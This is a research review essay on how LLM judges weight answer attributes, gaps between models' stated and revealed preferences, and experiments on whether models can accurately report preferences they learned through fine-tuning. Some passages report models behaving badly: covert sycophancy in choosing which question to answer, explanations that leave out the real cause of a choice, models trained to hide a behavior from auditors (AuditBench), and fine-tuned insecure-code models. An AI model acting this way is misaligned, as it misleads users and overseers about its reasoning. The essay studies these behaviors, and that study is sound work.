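*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) is the largest study of this kind on judges. It tested 21 judges, with up to 2.8 trillion parameters, on 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. Each judge gave an overall verdict on every pair and, in separate prompts, compared the two answers on each of 87 attributes, including correctness, verbosity, empathy and humor. The team asked each attribute question twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and kept a result only if the judge picked the same answer both times. The attribute questions took 182.7 million calls to the models.

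Judges often rated the differences between two answers the same way and still disagreed about which answer was better. In the main comparison, two judges that preferred different answers agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons, while judges that preferred the same answer agreed on 91.9%. This comparison covers 19 judges and leaves out the two smallest, which chose whichever answer came second about 80% of the time. In one case, the 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home-workout plans. All of them rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent reading rated the first more insightful. They seem to have disagreed about whether insight or specificity mattered more.

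Cao and colleagues call this a hidden consensus, but the 85.9% figure covers only comparisons on which both judges gave a consistent reading. When judges preferred different answers, only about 22% of comparisons met that condition. With a single reading of each attribute, agreement falls to 69.5%. It is also lower for some of the attributes that matter most. Across all 21 judges, those with opposite verdicts agreed 92.5% of the time on which answer was more verbose, but only 66.0% of the time on which had the correct final answer and 64.2% on which was more factually accurate, where chance agreement would be 50%.

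The team then fitted a regression to each judge's overall verdicts, using the judge's own attribute readings as the differences. The fitted weights predicted the verdicts with about 82% accuracy. To check whether the weights were stable, the team estimated them separately from two halves of the data. After a standard correction for using only half the data, the reliability was between 0.911 and 0.986 for every judge, where 1 means perfect agreement. The weights of different judges were much less alike, with an average correlation of 0.609. Estimation error explains little of this variation, because the correlation was 0.944 in a simulation where all the judges had identical weights. The variation also doesn't depend on the judges having read the answers differently, because when the team used the majority's attribute readings for every judge, the correlation was 0.575 and the predictions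 were almost as accurate.

Some of these differences would surprise someone who chose a judge by reputation. With the shared readings, all 19 judges gave correctness a positive weight, but Google's Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy, and its successor, Gemma-4-31B, gave more weight to following instructions. Mistral-Small-24B gave its largest positive weight to formatting. If these judges wrote rubrics from common sense, the rubrics would probably be much the same, so they could not describe all of the judges well.

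Judges differ in their attribute readings as well as their priorities. When Cao and colleagues replaced a judge's attribute readings with another judge's and kept its weights, prediction accuracy fell from 82.2% to 73.9%. When they replaced the weights and kept the readings, it fell to 79.9%. They warn that the two replacements are not equally large changes, so this doesn't settle which matters more. But an auditor with an accurate statement of a judge's weights would still be unable to predict many of its verdicts without also knowing its attribute readings.

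The team also kept each judge's attribute readings and replaced its weights with new ones fitted to the preferences recorded in each dataset. Average agreement with those preferences on new pairs rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. A formula outside the model applies the weights, as in the explicit aggregation used by Gunjal and colleagues.

### What fitted weights leave open

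Cao and colleagues state that their weights describe a judge's behavior, "not its internal computation." The formula could predict a judge's verdicts well even if the judge never compares the answers attribute by attribute and adds up the results. Agreement between a rubric and fitted weights is therefore evidence that the rubric is accurate, but not that it is grounded. Fitted weights can also misdescribe behavior, most often because attributes tend to occur together.

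Suppose the more correct answer in every pair is also the longer one, and the two differences are always equal. Then only the sum of the two weights affects the predictions. Weights of 1 and 2, 3 and 0, or 0 and 3 all give a probability of 0.95 for the better and longer answer, so no number of such verdicts could show which criterion the judge uses. Real attributes overlap less, but Cao and colleagues' list includes verbosity, elaboration, detail, breadth, depth and informativeness, which are hard to vary separately. Their regression also penalizes large weights, which tends to spread the credit among overlapping attributes. On a scale where the average attribute has an importance of 1, final-answer correctness scored 3.9 and verbosity 0.8. The low verbosity score doesn't show that the judges were nearly indifferent to length, because the regression may have credited some of length's effect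 to the overlapping attributes.

Earlier work on judges ran into the same difficulty. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked judges which chatbot's answers they preferred overall and on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Their instructions did not rank the five criteria. Across the chatbots, style scores correlated with overall scores at 0.999 on average, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. A judge that liked an answer for any reason might also have praised its style, so these correlations don't establish that style decided the overall preferences. Feuer and colleagues acknowledge that the criteria are not independent.

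Changing the answers gives better evidence of a judge's criteria than correlating the scores. Feuer and colleagues altered one chatbot's answers in one respect at a time and had a judge score them again. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the chatbot's score by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible lowered it by 63%, although the model that rewrote them had instructions to keep every factual claim. A sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The loss from compression suggests that this judge penalized short answers. The comparison between sarcasm and errors is less informative, because one wrong fact in a good answer is a smaller change than an obnoxious tone throughout.

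The formula also assumes that each attribute always pushes the verdict in the same direction. Suppose a judge prefers longer answers up to about a page and shorter ones beyond that. Its fitted weight for length would be positive on a dataset of brief answers and negative on a dataset of long ones. The weight could be close to zero on a mixture of the two, which would wrongly suggest that length has no effect on the verdicts. A rubric that included "as much detail as fits on a page" would describe this judge's preference more accurately than the fitted weight does. Cao and colleagues chose the linear formula because it is simple to measure and interpret, and they note that judges may combine attributes in other ways.

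Finally, a judge may apply different criteria to different questions, perhaps looking mainly for correctness in answers about drug doses and for warmth in replies to someone who is grieving. A single set of weights averages over these criteria and may describe neither case. A researcher can fit weights for one type of question at a time, but then has fewer verdicts to work with. When Cao and colleagues fitted weights within each dataset, the correlations between estimates from two halves of the data fell to between 0.19 and 0.78. A rubric for a narrow type of question is therefore harder to check than a general one, unless the researcher can collect many more verdicts of that type.

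### Values in the abstract and choices in particular cases

Economists distinguish between stated preferences, which people report, and revealed preferences, which are inferred from their choices. A model's rubric is a statement of its preferences, while weights fitted to its choices are an estimate of its revealed preferences. Most research on this distinction in language models has studied moral and practical values rather than criteria for judging answers, but it shows how easily the method of asking can create or hide a gap between stated and revealed preferences.

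Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions that each offered a choice between two principles, and paired each question with several concrete situations. They asked every general question in ten wordings, then compared how often the model chose each principle with how often it chose the matching option in the concrete situations. The two proportions differed by an average of 0.371 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model would show a difference of about that size if it endorsed a principle 90% of the time in general and followed it a little over half the time in particular cases. The team also tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet but left it out of the comparison because it gave neutral replies to 84% of the general questions.

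In one example, GPT-4.1 agreed that people put physical attractiveness ahead of financial success when choosing partners. When prompted to play Peter, it chose a very attractive woman over one who earned more. When prompted to play Kate, who had the same looks and income as Peter, it chose the man who earned more. Asked to explain Kate's choice, it cited compatibility and long-term stability but not gender, the only thing that had changed. The model gave a plausible explanation that left out the cause, as did the shoppers who never mentioned the position of the stockings.

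This is good evidence against the explanation but weaker evidence of a gap between stated and revealed values. The general question was about what people prioritize, not what the model prefers, and the model could answer without contradiction that most people put looks first and that a woman in Kate's position would not. Other items allow a cleaner comparison. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it steered a self-driving car into one person to spare five, but it refused to steer into two people to spare five. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote a limited number of prompts by hand. The gap also varied widely between topics. For GPT-4.1, it averaged 0.203 on questions of fairness and 0.617 on questions about returning favors.

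Claude's neutral replies point to a more general problem, which Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) studied in 24 models in *Mind the Gap*. They got each model's stated ranking of 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, by asking it to choose between pairs of them. They got its revealed ranking from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas in which different actions served different values. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two rankings, which compares only their order. In some conditions the model had to pick a side, while in others it could also reply that the two options were equal or that the choice depended on the circumstances.

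| Comparing values in the abstract | Choosing in dilemmas | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Must pick a side | Must pick a side | Correlations vary widely between models, with about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May give a neutral reply | Must pick a side | Correlations are much higher, with about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May give a neutral reply | May give a neutral reply | Correlations are near zero or negative for many models |

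The same models therefore look fairly consistent or very inconsistent depending on which replies the researcher allows. The team discarded neutral replies before ranking the values. In the abstract comparisons, this removed pairs on which a model had no firm preference, and the remaining choices were a better guide to its behavior. In the dilemmas, some models gave so many neutral replies that hardly any choices remained to rank. The low correlations in the last row are so weak as evidence that the models contradicted themselves because a model that answers "it depends" to most dilemmas may have no fixed order of priorities.

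Rubrics with numerical weights have the same weakness as forced choices. If a prompt tells a judge to divide 100 points between correctness and clarity, the judge will do so even if it has no settled priority between them, and its numbers will look as definite as if it had one. A researcher could let the judge reply that the balance depends on the question, or ask repeatedly and see whether the numbers change.

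Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap by putting each model's stated ranking in its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, and repeating the dilemmas. A few small models, including Gemma-3-4B, became somewhat more consistent with their rankings, but many became less so, and the Claude models consistently got worse. Earlier research they cite found an improvement of about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. A long list of priorities in a prompt is evidently a weak way to control a model's choices, even when the model supplied the list.

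People show a similar gap on a comparable test. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 people in the United States a standard questionnaire about ten basic values, including security, achievement and benevolence. They then asked them to choose among four actions that expressed different values, in situations taken from Reddit posts asking for advice. The average correlation between the values in the questionnaire and the values in the choices was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people, so by this measure the models were only slightly less consistent. But each correlation rests on just ten values, and how often someone chooses an action that expresses achievement, for example, depends partly on how sensible that action is in the situation.

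Huang and colleagues also found that the ten models made almost identical choices, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. Among the people, correlations ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. A description of any one model would therefore have fitted the others equally well, which makes it hard to tell whether a model's self-description draws on anything specific to that model. The judges in Cao and colleagues' study are better suited to testing this because their weights differed much more. When the prompts were reworded, scores varied by an average of 9.3% on the questionnaire and 2.5% in the situations, so some of the gap probably comes from unstable statements rather than unstable behavior.

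### Choices that the model has to carry out

A dilemma about a self-driving car is still hypothetical. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that Gu and colleagues' concrete situations do not reveal preferences at all, because nothing follows from the model's reply. In their experiments, 20 models chose between two tasks and then had to do the one they had chosen. Judging is closer to this design than to a dilemma, because when a judge picks the better of two answers, the verdict is its real output and a developer may use it as a reward.

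In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. For the same amount of output, models usually chose the short version more often when the work was tedious, and this difference was greater in more capable models. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and researchers estimated how 15 features of the questions affected the choice. Models preferred questions on which they could be very helpful, and avoided obscene questions and those whose honest answer the user would not want to hear.

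Wang and colleagues report these effects in Elo points, the units of chess ratings, which are based on the same logistic formula used for judges. The penalty for an unwelcome truth was 310 points, equivalent to a fitted weight of about −1.8. Given two questions that differed only in this respect, a model would choose the one with the unwelcome answer about 14% of the time. They call this covert sycophancy because the model avoids disappointing the user by answering a different question. They did not ask the models to state their preferences, so the study doesn't show whether the models would have admitted to this one.

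Interpreting these choices also depends on how each question's features were labeled. Language models did the labeling and agreed only moderately, and Wang and colleagues note that a preference could be caused by something that merely tends to accompany a label. For example, questions with unwelcome answers might also be vaguer or more personal. Having to do the chosen task makes the choice more realistic but doesn't separate features that occur together.

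### What people reward in a chatbot's answers

Psychologists have long used people's repeated judgments to estimate how much weight they give to different pieces of information, a method called policy capturing. They then ask people to state their weights and compare these with the estimates. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) report in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* that such studies have generally found that people have only partial insight into their own judgments. Their own study applies the method to rating a chatbot's answers, a kind of judgment that language models now make.

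Chen and colleagues analyzed existing data from 1,396 people, who first rated how important seven attributes of a chatbot's answers were to them, including factuality, creativity and safety. Each person then held several conversations. Up to four models replied to the opening message, and the person rated each reply from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 rated replies from 21 models. Chen and colleagues compared replies to the same message, so that differences between topics or between generous and strict raters could not affect the results.

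The feature most strongly associated with high ratings was length, which did not appear in the survey. An increase of one standard deviation in length, a typical amount of variation between replies to the same message, was associated with 5.56 more rating points. Relevance to the message was associated with 3.69 more points and lists and headings with 1.93 more, while refusals and disclaimers were associated with 2.14 fewer. The data are observational, so longer replies may also have been better in ways that the team did not measure.

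Whether people's stated priorities matched their ratings depended on how the researchers measured the attributes. The researchers first used simple properties of the text, such as counts of numbers and capitalized words to measure how factual and informative a reply was. People who said an attribute was important to them gave these properties no more weight than others did, and the average effect was 0.00 rating points. The researchers then used other participants' opinions to measure how strong each model was on an attribute. By this measure, each standard deviation of additional stated importance went with 0.85 more rating points for models that others considered strong on the attribute.

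A researcher who had used only the text measures would have concluded that people do not know what they value. Much of the problem lay in the measures, since counting capitalized words is a poor way to tell whether a reply is informative. The other measure also had the advantage of averaging many people's opinions, which reduced noise. Researchers can make the same mistake when they test language models. If a judge reports that it values clarity and a researcher measures clarity by sentence length, a mismatch may show only that the two mean different things by the word. Cao and colleagues avoided this particular error by using the judge's own attribute readings.

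It also makes a correct report less informative about what causes the verdict. In the survey data, people perceived longer replies as more factual. Someone could sincerely report choosing a reply because it seemed factual, even if much of that impression came from its length. The same may be true of the pasta judge. If five paragraphs and some headings make an answer seem more correct to it, its own readings will indicate that it chooses by correctness, and the researcher will discover the influence of length only by measuring length separately.

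Researchers can measure one model's priorities more reliably than one person's, because a model can judge tens of thousands of pairs. The people in the study held about six conversations each. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights from two halves of those conversations, the average correlation between the two estimates was 0.02. The sample was too small to measure any individual's priorities, although a separate analysis found that people differed consistently in how much length mattered to them. For the judges in Cao and colleagues' study, the corresponding correlations were between 0.84 and 0.97, without the correction for using half the data. Researchers can therefore check a particular judge's rubric against that judge's own weights, which is rarely possible for a person.

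Participants who wrote after a conversation that they wanted shorter answers gave length less weight in their other conversations, and those who wanted longer answers gave it more. The survey of their relative priorities among the seven attributes did not predict this. An auditor may therefore learn more by asking a judge directly about length than by asking how much it values informativeness. She would still have to check the reply against the judge's verdicts, because the judge in the worked example stated that length counted for nothing and then gave it twice the weight of correctness.

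## Whether a model can report weights it has learned

A judge that says it gives most weight to correctness may have taken that answer from common sense, even if its fitted weights match. Researchers can largely rule this out by training a model to have preferences with randomly chosen weights. They then know what a correct report would contain, and a general idea of what people value won't help the model write one.

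### From simple rules to risky choices

An early test of this kind used rules instead of weights. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) built ArticulateRules, a dataset of five-word strings labeled true or false by a simple rule, such as whether the string contains the word "lizard". A model reads labeled examples and then labels new strings, including some altered to catch a model that has learned a slightly different rule. It then has to identify the rule, either by picking from two descriptions or by writing its own.

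On the three rules it applied best, GPT-4 picked the right description every time but wrote a correct one only 72% of the time. GPT-3 did no better than chance at picking and wrote a correct description 7% of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 until it applied ten of the rules with more than 90% accuracy, but it never described one correctly in 200 attempts. Further training on correct descriptions of other rules barely helped, and GPT-3 still never correctly described seven of the ten.

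GPT-3's failures show that a model can follow a rule it can't state. GPT-4's successes are harder to interpret because the prompt contained labeled examples. GPT-4 could have worked out the rule from these without knowing anything about its own labeling. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot distinguish this kind of inference from self-knowledge.

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues ran tests without such examples in the prompt. They fine-tuned models to make risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one, then asked the models about their attitude to risk in a new conversation. The models tended to describe themselves as risk-seeking, though the training data never described them that way. Other models, fine-tuned to write insecure code or to steer a user into saying a particular word, could also report this to some extent.

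Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated these tests on open models in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They used adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that fine-tuning adds without changing the original ones. Even with the smallest kind of adapter, attached to a single layer, the models described their trained behavior correctly in all of their answers about risk, 85% of those about code, and 56% to 66% of those about the word game. The team got similar results without an adapter by adding one fixed vector to the model's activations.

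Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) report a finding that may explain this in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. Fine-tuning on tasks like these often amounts to adding a constant vector that pushes the model toward a general concept. A push toward risk could make a model choose risky lotteries and, separately, answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, which would be causal bypassing. Betley and colleagues call this a common cause, meaning "two different effects of the same training data," in a passage quoted in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*.

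### One hundred characters with random preferences

A model that has to say whether it prefers risk or safety will be right half the time by guessing. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for much more detailed reports. They created 100 characters, each with one type of decision to make. Macbeth chose between condos, for example, and Jason Bourne between central vacuum systems. The two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. For each character, the team drew five weights at random between −100 and 100, and the character preferred the option with the higher score:

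score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Here w is an attribute's weight and x is the option's value on that attribute, rescaled so that different units are comparable. A negative weight means that more of the attribute makes the option worse. Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for floor area and 30 for ceiling height, the rescaled values run from 0 to 1, and two condos differ only in these two attributes. The first has a value of 0.75 on both, so its score is −60 + 22.5 = −37.5. The second has a value of 0.25 on both, so its score is −20 + 7.5 = −12.5. Macbeth therefore chooses the smaller condo with the lower ceiling, which few people would have predicted.

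Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all. The examples contained the options and the choice but not the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices for each character, and the team used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind them. These estimates correlated with the random target weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so both models had learned most of what could be learned from the examples.

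The team gave the models more pairs of options in new conversations and asked them to report how heavily they had weighted each attribute, on a scale from −100 to 100, without stating their choice. The team averaged ten reports for each character. The models could not see their earlier choices, so they could not infer the weights from them.

| Weights compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
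| Fitted weights and random targets | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported weights and fitted weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports from the original model, before any fine-tuning, and the same fitted weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reported and fitted weights after training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reported and fitted weights for new characters, before training on correct reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Reported and fitted weights for new characters, after training on correct reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

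The correlation of 0.54 is well above zero, but the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the fitted weights. General knowledge explains little of the correlation, because the original models had the same knowledge and their reports were almost unrelated to the fitted weights. The experiment doesn't test for privileged access, though, because the original models had not seen the 5,000 choices, and an outsider who had seen them could have estimated the weights by regression.

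In their second experiment, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned each model on correct reports for 50 of the characters and tested it on the other 50, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the highest psychologists have found for people on similar tasks, about 0.80. The team used the random targets as the correct answers, not the fitted weights, because a model's departures from the targets probably came from common sense. Training the model to report those departures could have taught it to guess from common sense.

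The third experiment used 100 new characters whose preferences had not been trained into the models. In one example, Jean Valjean chooses a cereal. Training on correct reports for the original characters also made the models' reports about the new ones more accurate, with increases from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Plunkett and colleagues call these native preferences, although they are the model's ideas about what a fictional character would like. The models could use common sense to produce both the choices and the reports, so accurate reports are weaker evidence of self-knowledge here than in the first experiment.

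The improvement may also come from the model learning the sign convention rather than gaining self-knowledge. The prompt has the model report "how heavily" it weighted each attribute but does not explain what a negative number means. A model that strongly prefers quiet could reasonably report a weight of 90 for noise, while the regression would give noise a weight near −90. Examples of correct reports would teach the model the convention and so improve its reports for every character. A researcher could check this by explaining the convention in the prompt and measuring how much of the improvement remains.

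Plunkett and colleagues say that they did not test whether the models were introspecting, and that fine-tuning on choices could have given the models a tendency to report the right weights as a side effect. Singh and colleagues credit the study with strong controls against guessing from the prompt but agree that the reports may reflect stored self-knowledge rather than monitoring of the decision. The simplest common cause of the reports and the choices would be a constant push toward a single concept, but this is unlikely because it would have to produce 500 different numbers, about half of them negative. To find out whether the reports and the choices share a mechanism, researchers have to look inside the model.

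### Accurate choices first, accurate reports later

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the first experiment on open models, whose parameters and activations they could examine. They call the correlation between reported and fitted weights "faithfulness", which measures only accuracy, and reserve "introspection" for reports that are both accurate and grounded. They trained adapters for five Qwen3 models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) on the choices of 100 characters. None of the models was trained to report the weights.

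Before this fine-tuning, every model except the smallest reported its weights more accurately than chance, probably because common sense guided both its choices and its reports. All five models then learned to choose by the random weights, with correlations of about 0.9 between fitted and target weights. Their reports did not match the new weights as closely, and only the largest model, Qwen3-32B, began to regain its original reporting accuracy. Common sense could not explain that recovery, because the new weights were random.

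The team then trained another adapter for Qwen3-32B with slightly different settings and compared two checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. At checkpoint 1,000, the fitted weights correlated with the targets at 0.82, but the reported weights correlated with the fitted weights at only 0.25. By checkpoint 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. A researcher who tested only the earlier checkpoint could have concluded that the model could not report what it had learned.

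The delay did not appear when the team repeated the training on Google's Gemma-4 31B. Accurate reports either developed alongside accurate choices or did not develop at all. Among the runs that learned the preferences well, some had correlations of at least 0.8 between reported and fitted weights, and the rest had 0.3 or less. A model can therefore learn to choose accurately without learning to report its weights accurately, even when another copy of the same model learns both from the same task.

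Early in training, Qwen3-32B also reported its weights much better when it could reason in writing before replying. The team tested this in a single run and does not explain the result. The model may have used its reasoning to work through a few imaginary choices and infer its preferences from them. If so, the early copy had the information it needed but could not turn it into a number without intermediate steps.

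### Where the model stores a preference

Atkinson and colleagues suspected that the early and late copies of Qwen3-32B stored the preferences in different layers. An adapter changes every layer, so they removed its changes from the first layer, then the first two, and so on through all 64. They also worked backward from the last layer. At each step they measured how well the model's choices and reports still matched the targets. The late copy responded to the removals five or six layers earlier than the early copy, which suggests that its preferences had moved toward the beginning of the network. A Gemma-4 model with accurate reports also showed storage in early layers.

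The position matters because a model runs its layers in order. If information about Macbeth's taste in condos enters only near the end, it can still affect the choice between A and B, but it arrives too late for any earlier layers that help turn information into a written answer. Atkinson and colleagues propose that a model can report the preference accurately once it enters early enough for this existing mechanism to use it.

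They tested the idea on Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers and had failed to report accurately after ordinary training. This time they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers and left the rest unchanged. The model's reports were much more accurate than when they trained later layers too, and its choices remained good. Training fewer layers also makes the adapter smaller, which might have caused the improvement, so they tried training only late layers. The correlation between reported and fitted weights was then about zero or negative. This is better evidence than the removals, because the team chose where the model could store its preferences and the accuracy of its reports changed as a result. It does not explain why preferences moved to earlier layers in the 32B model without being forced to.

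The experiments may also help explain an odd result from the smaller models. After training, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B had clearly negative correlations between reported and fitted weights, so a model that had learned to prefer small condos for Macbeth would tend to report that it favored large ones. Atkinson and colleagues found the same pattern in the 14B model when training could change its later layers. They speculate that preferences stored late in the network produce these reversed reports, but they describe the result as unexplained.

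A negative correlation is more informative than a correlation of zero. The weights were random, so if the models had been guessing, their reports would have been uncorrelated with the weights. The reports must therefore have contained some information about the weights. They may still be wrong about the preferences they depend on. An auditor who knew that a model's reports were reliably reversed could correct them, but she would have to measure the model's choices to find that out.

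### A test for grounding

Sherburn and colleagues suggested in 2024 that a model's explanations of its classifications are more likely to be faithful if the same parts of the model produce both. Atkinson and colleagues turned this into a test. If a report is grounded in the preference it describes, the parts of the adapter that matter for the choice should also matter for the report. If training produced the preference and the report separately, they could rely on different parts.

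The team first needed models that made the same choices but differed in the accuracy of their reports. To make each pair, they added a small extra adapter to the early and late copies of Qwen3-32B, left the copies themselves unchanged, and trained both adapters on the same examples of a new character's preferences. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well and the correlation between reported and fitted weights was above 0.9 for the model built on the late copy and below 0.3 for the one built on the early copy.

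They then gradually turned each extra adapter up from zero to full strength and estimated how much each of its components contributed to the model's output. They did this once for the choice between A and B and once for the numbers in the report, which gave two lists of importance scores for each model. They compared the lists using cosine similarity, which they call attribution similarity here. It is 1 if the two lists have the same pattern and about 0 if they are unrelated.

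The average was 0.34 for models with accurate reports and 0.08 for models with inaccurate ones, a difference with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.36. Both groups relied most on layer 38 when reporting. The accurate models also relied most on it when choosing, while the inaccurate models relied most on layer 49. The inaccurate models' reports apparently drew on a part of the network where the new preference had little influence.

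Importance scores are estimates, so the team also switched components on and off. For each extra adapter, they ranked its weight matrices, the blocks of numbers that make it up, by importance for one task, then switched on only the top few and tested the model on the other task. Models with accurate reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than the others to recover a given share of the adapter's full effect. Even matrices chosen at random did better in these models than in the others. This shows directly that the two tasks share more of the adapter when reports are accurate.

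However, all the accurate models in this comparison use the late copy of Qwen3-32B and all the inaccurate ones use the early copy, so the two groups also differ in how long their shared base had trained. Longer training might increase the overlap between choosing and reporting for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The team also ran a cleaner test, comparing 100 characters within the early copy. The correlation between attribution similarity and the accuracy of the reports was only 0.197, with a confidence interval from 0.006 to 0.375. Atkinson and colleagues call this a sign of life, which seems about right.

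The results still make complete causal bypassing less likely for the accurate models, because some components affect both their choices and their reports. Suppose an adapter stores Macbeth's dislike of large condos in one place, and both the choice and the report depend on it. If further training reversed that preference, both would change, so the report would be grounded in Lindsey's sense. But a shared store of preferences would not be the second, monitoring process that Singh and colleagues require for introspection.

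An auditor could not yet use the test on a particular judge. The two groups' scores overlap, so a low score may come from a model whose reports are accurate. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that some of these models could be "correct confabulators," which give the right answer by an ungrounded route. Their method distinguishes groups of models, and they have tried it only on adapters with known linear preferences over five attributes. Most judges' preferences are spread across billions of parameters rather than contained in a small adapter. If the method did work on such judges, its great advantage would be that auditors wouldn't need to know which report is correct, because it compares how the model produces its choices and reports without examining what the reports say.

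### Training models to explain their own computations

Plunkett and colleagues improved reports of weights by training on correct examples. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, applied the same approach to what happens inside a model. They used existing analysis methods to obtain correct answers to three types of question about a target model. They then fine-tuned a copy of the target and a different model on these answers, and compared the two.

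In the first task, the model had to describe a feature, a pattern in the activations that responds to a certain kind of input, such as names of cities. In the second, the researchers replaced some of the target's activations while it was completing a sentence such as "Paris is the capital of", and the model had to predict how the output would change. In the third, the target answered a multiple-choice question that included a hint such as "Hint: B", and the model had to predict whether the answer would change without the hint, and to what.

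| Task | Fine-tuned copy of the target | Different fine-tuned model | Target without this training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a feature of Llama-3.1-8B (score out of 100) | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Predicting the effect of changed activations in Qwen3-8B (exact answers) | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Predicting the effect of removing a hint from Qwen3-8B's prompt (exact answers) | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

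Training made the largest difference. Without it, Qwen3-8B predicted for only 8.6% of the questions that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that this happened in about half of them. The fine-tuned copy of Llama-3.1-8B reached between 71% and 89% of its final performance, depending on the measure, after training on less than 1% of the examples of features.

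The copy did better than the other model on all three tasks, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. But the first task suggests that being similar to the target matters more than being the same model. Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative of the target, scored 77.0 on the target's features, slightly above the target's own copy. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored only 63.9, or 74.1 when the team first trained a mapping between the two models' activations. This fits what Song and colleagues warn about, that a model may predict itself well because no other model is more like it. Li and colleagues also note that their explainers are not strictly explaining themselves, since fine-tuning changes the copy but not the target.

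The hint task is closest to what an auditor wants from a judge, because it concerns how part of the prompt influences an answer. A judge could learn in the same way to predict whether its verdict would change if the auditor removed the headings from an answer. It might do this just by simulating itself, as in the study by Binder and colleagues. The auditor could also remove the headings and ask for another verdict. Self-explanation is more valuable for questions that take a lot of work to answer by experiment, such as what thousands of internal features represent. Li and colleagues advise checking the explanations with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

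*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) provides similar evidence. The study interfered with the computations of eight open models and asked them whether this had happened. Their reports were no better than guesses, although simple probes could detect the interference from the activations with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0%. A model fine-tuned to report this type of interference was almost always right. A model can evidently contain information that it cannot put into words until it is trained to do so.

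### Criteria that the model has to name

A judge that writes a rubric has a harder task than the models that played Macbeth, because it has to think of the criteria before it can weight them. The Macbeth prompts named the five attributes, so the models only had to supply a number for each. ArticulateRules gives some idea of how much this matters. GPT-4 was better at picking a rule from two descriptions than at writing one, and the fine-tuned GPT-3 picked the right description more often than chance on about half of the ten rules that it could not write.

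A model given a list of criteria also can't leave any out. The prompt named all the randomly weighted criteria, which were the only things supposed to affect Macbeth's choice. The judge in the pasta case could omit length, and a correlation calculated only over the criteria it named would not reflect the omission. Plunkett's correlations therefore show how accurately a model can weight a complete list, but not how likely it is to produce one.

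The attributes in these experiments were also unusually easy to read. The prompt stated their values, such as a noise level of 68 decibels for a vacuum system, while a judge has to work out for itself whether an answer is correct or clear. Each preference applied to one character making one type of decision, so the prompt always contained a name that could help the model retrieve the right weights. A judge asked how it grades answers in general has no such cue to which of its habits are relevant.

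A researcher could measure the gap by training judges to follow random weights on correctness, length, formatting and several other attributes. She would first ask each judge for a rubric without mentioning the attributes, then list them all and ask for their weights. If a judge left length out of its rubric but later gave it an accurate weight, it could report the preference only when prompted. If the weight was also wrong, the judge probably couldn't report the preference at all.

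In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) did something similar for behaviors in general. They fine-tuned hundreds of variants of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known behavior. One group of 98 learned simple decision rules, such as always choosing the cheapest home. The team had removed any mention of the rule from the responses used to train them. They then trained a single adapter that makes a variant describe its behavior in its own words. Some of their questions came very close to asking for a rubric, such as what heuristics the model relies on for a certain type of task.

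The adapter worked on variants outside its training data, and it worked better in larger models. In tests on the Qwen3 family, the share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% in one with 14 billion. Without the adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. The adapter also helped with AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to hide a behavior when questioned. An AI agent investigating these models identified the behavior within ten guesses 59% of the time with the adapter, compared with 53% with the next best tool.

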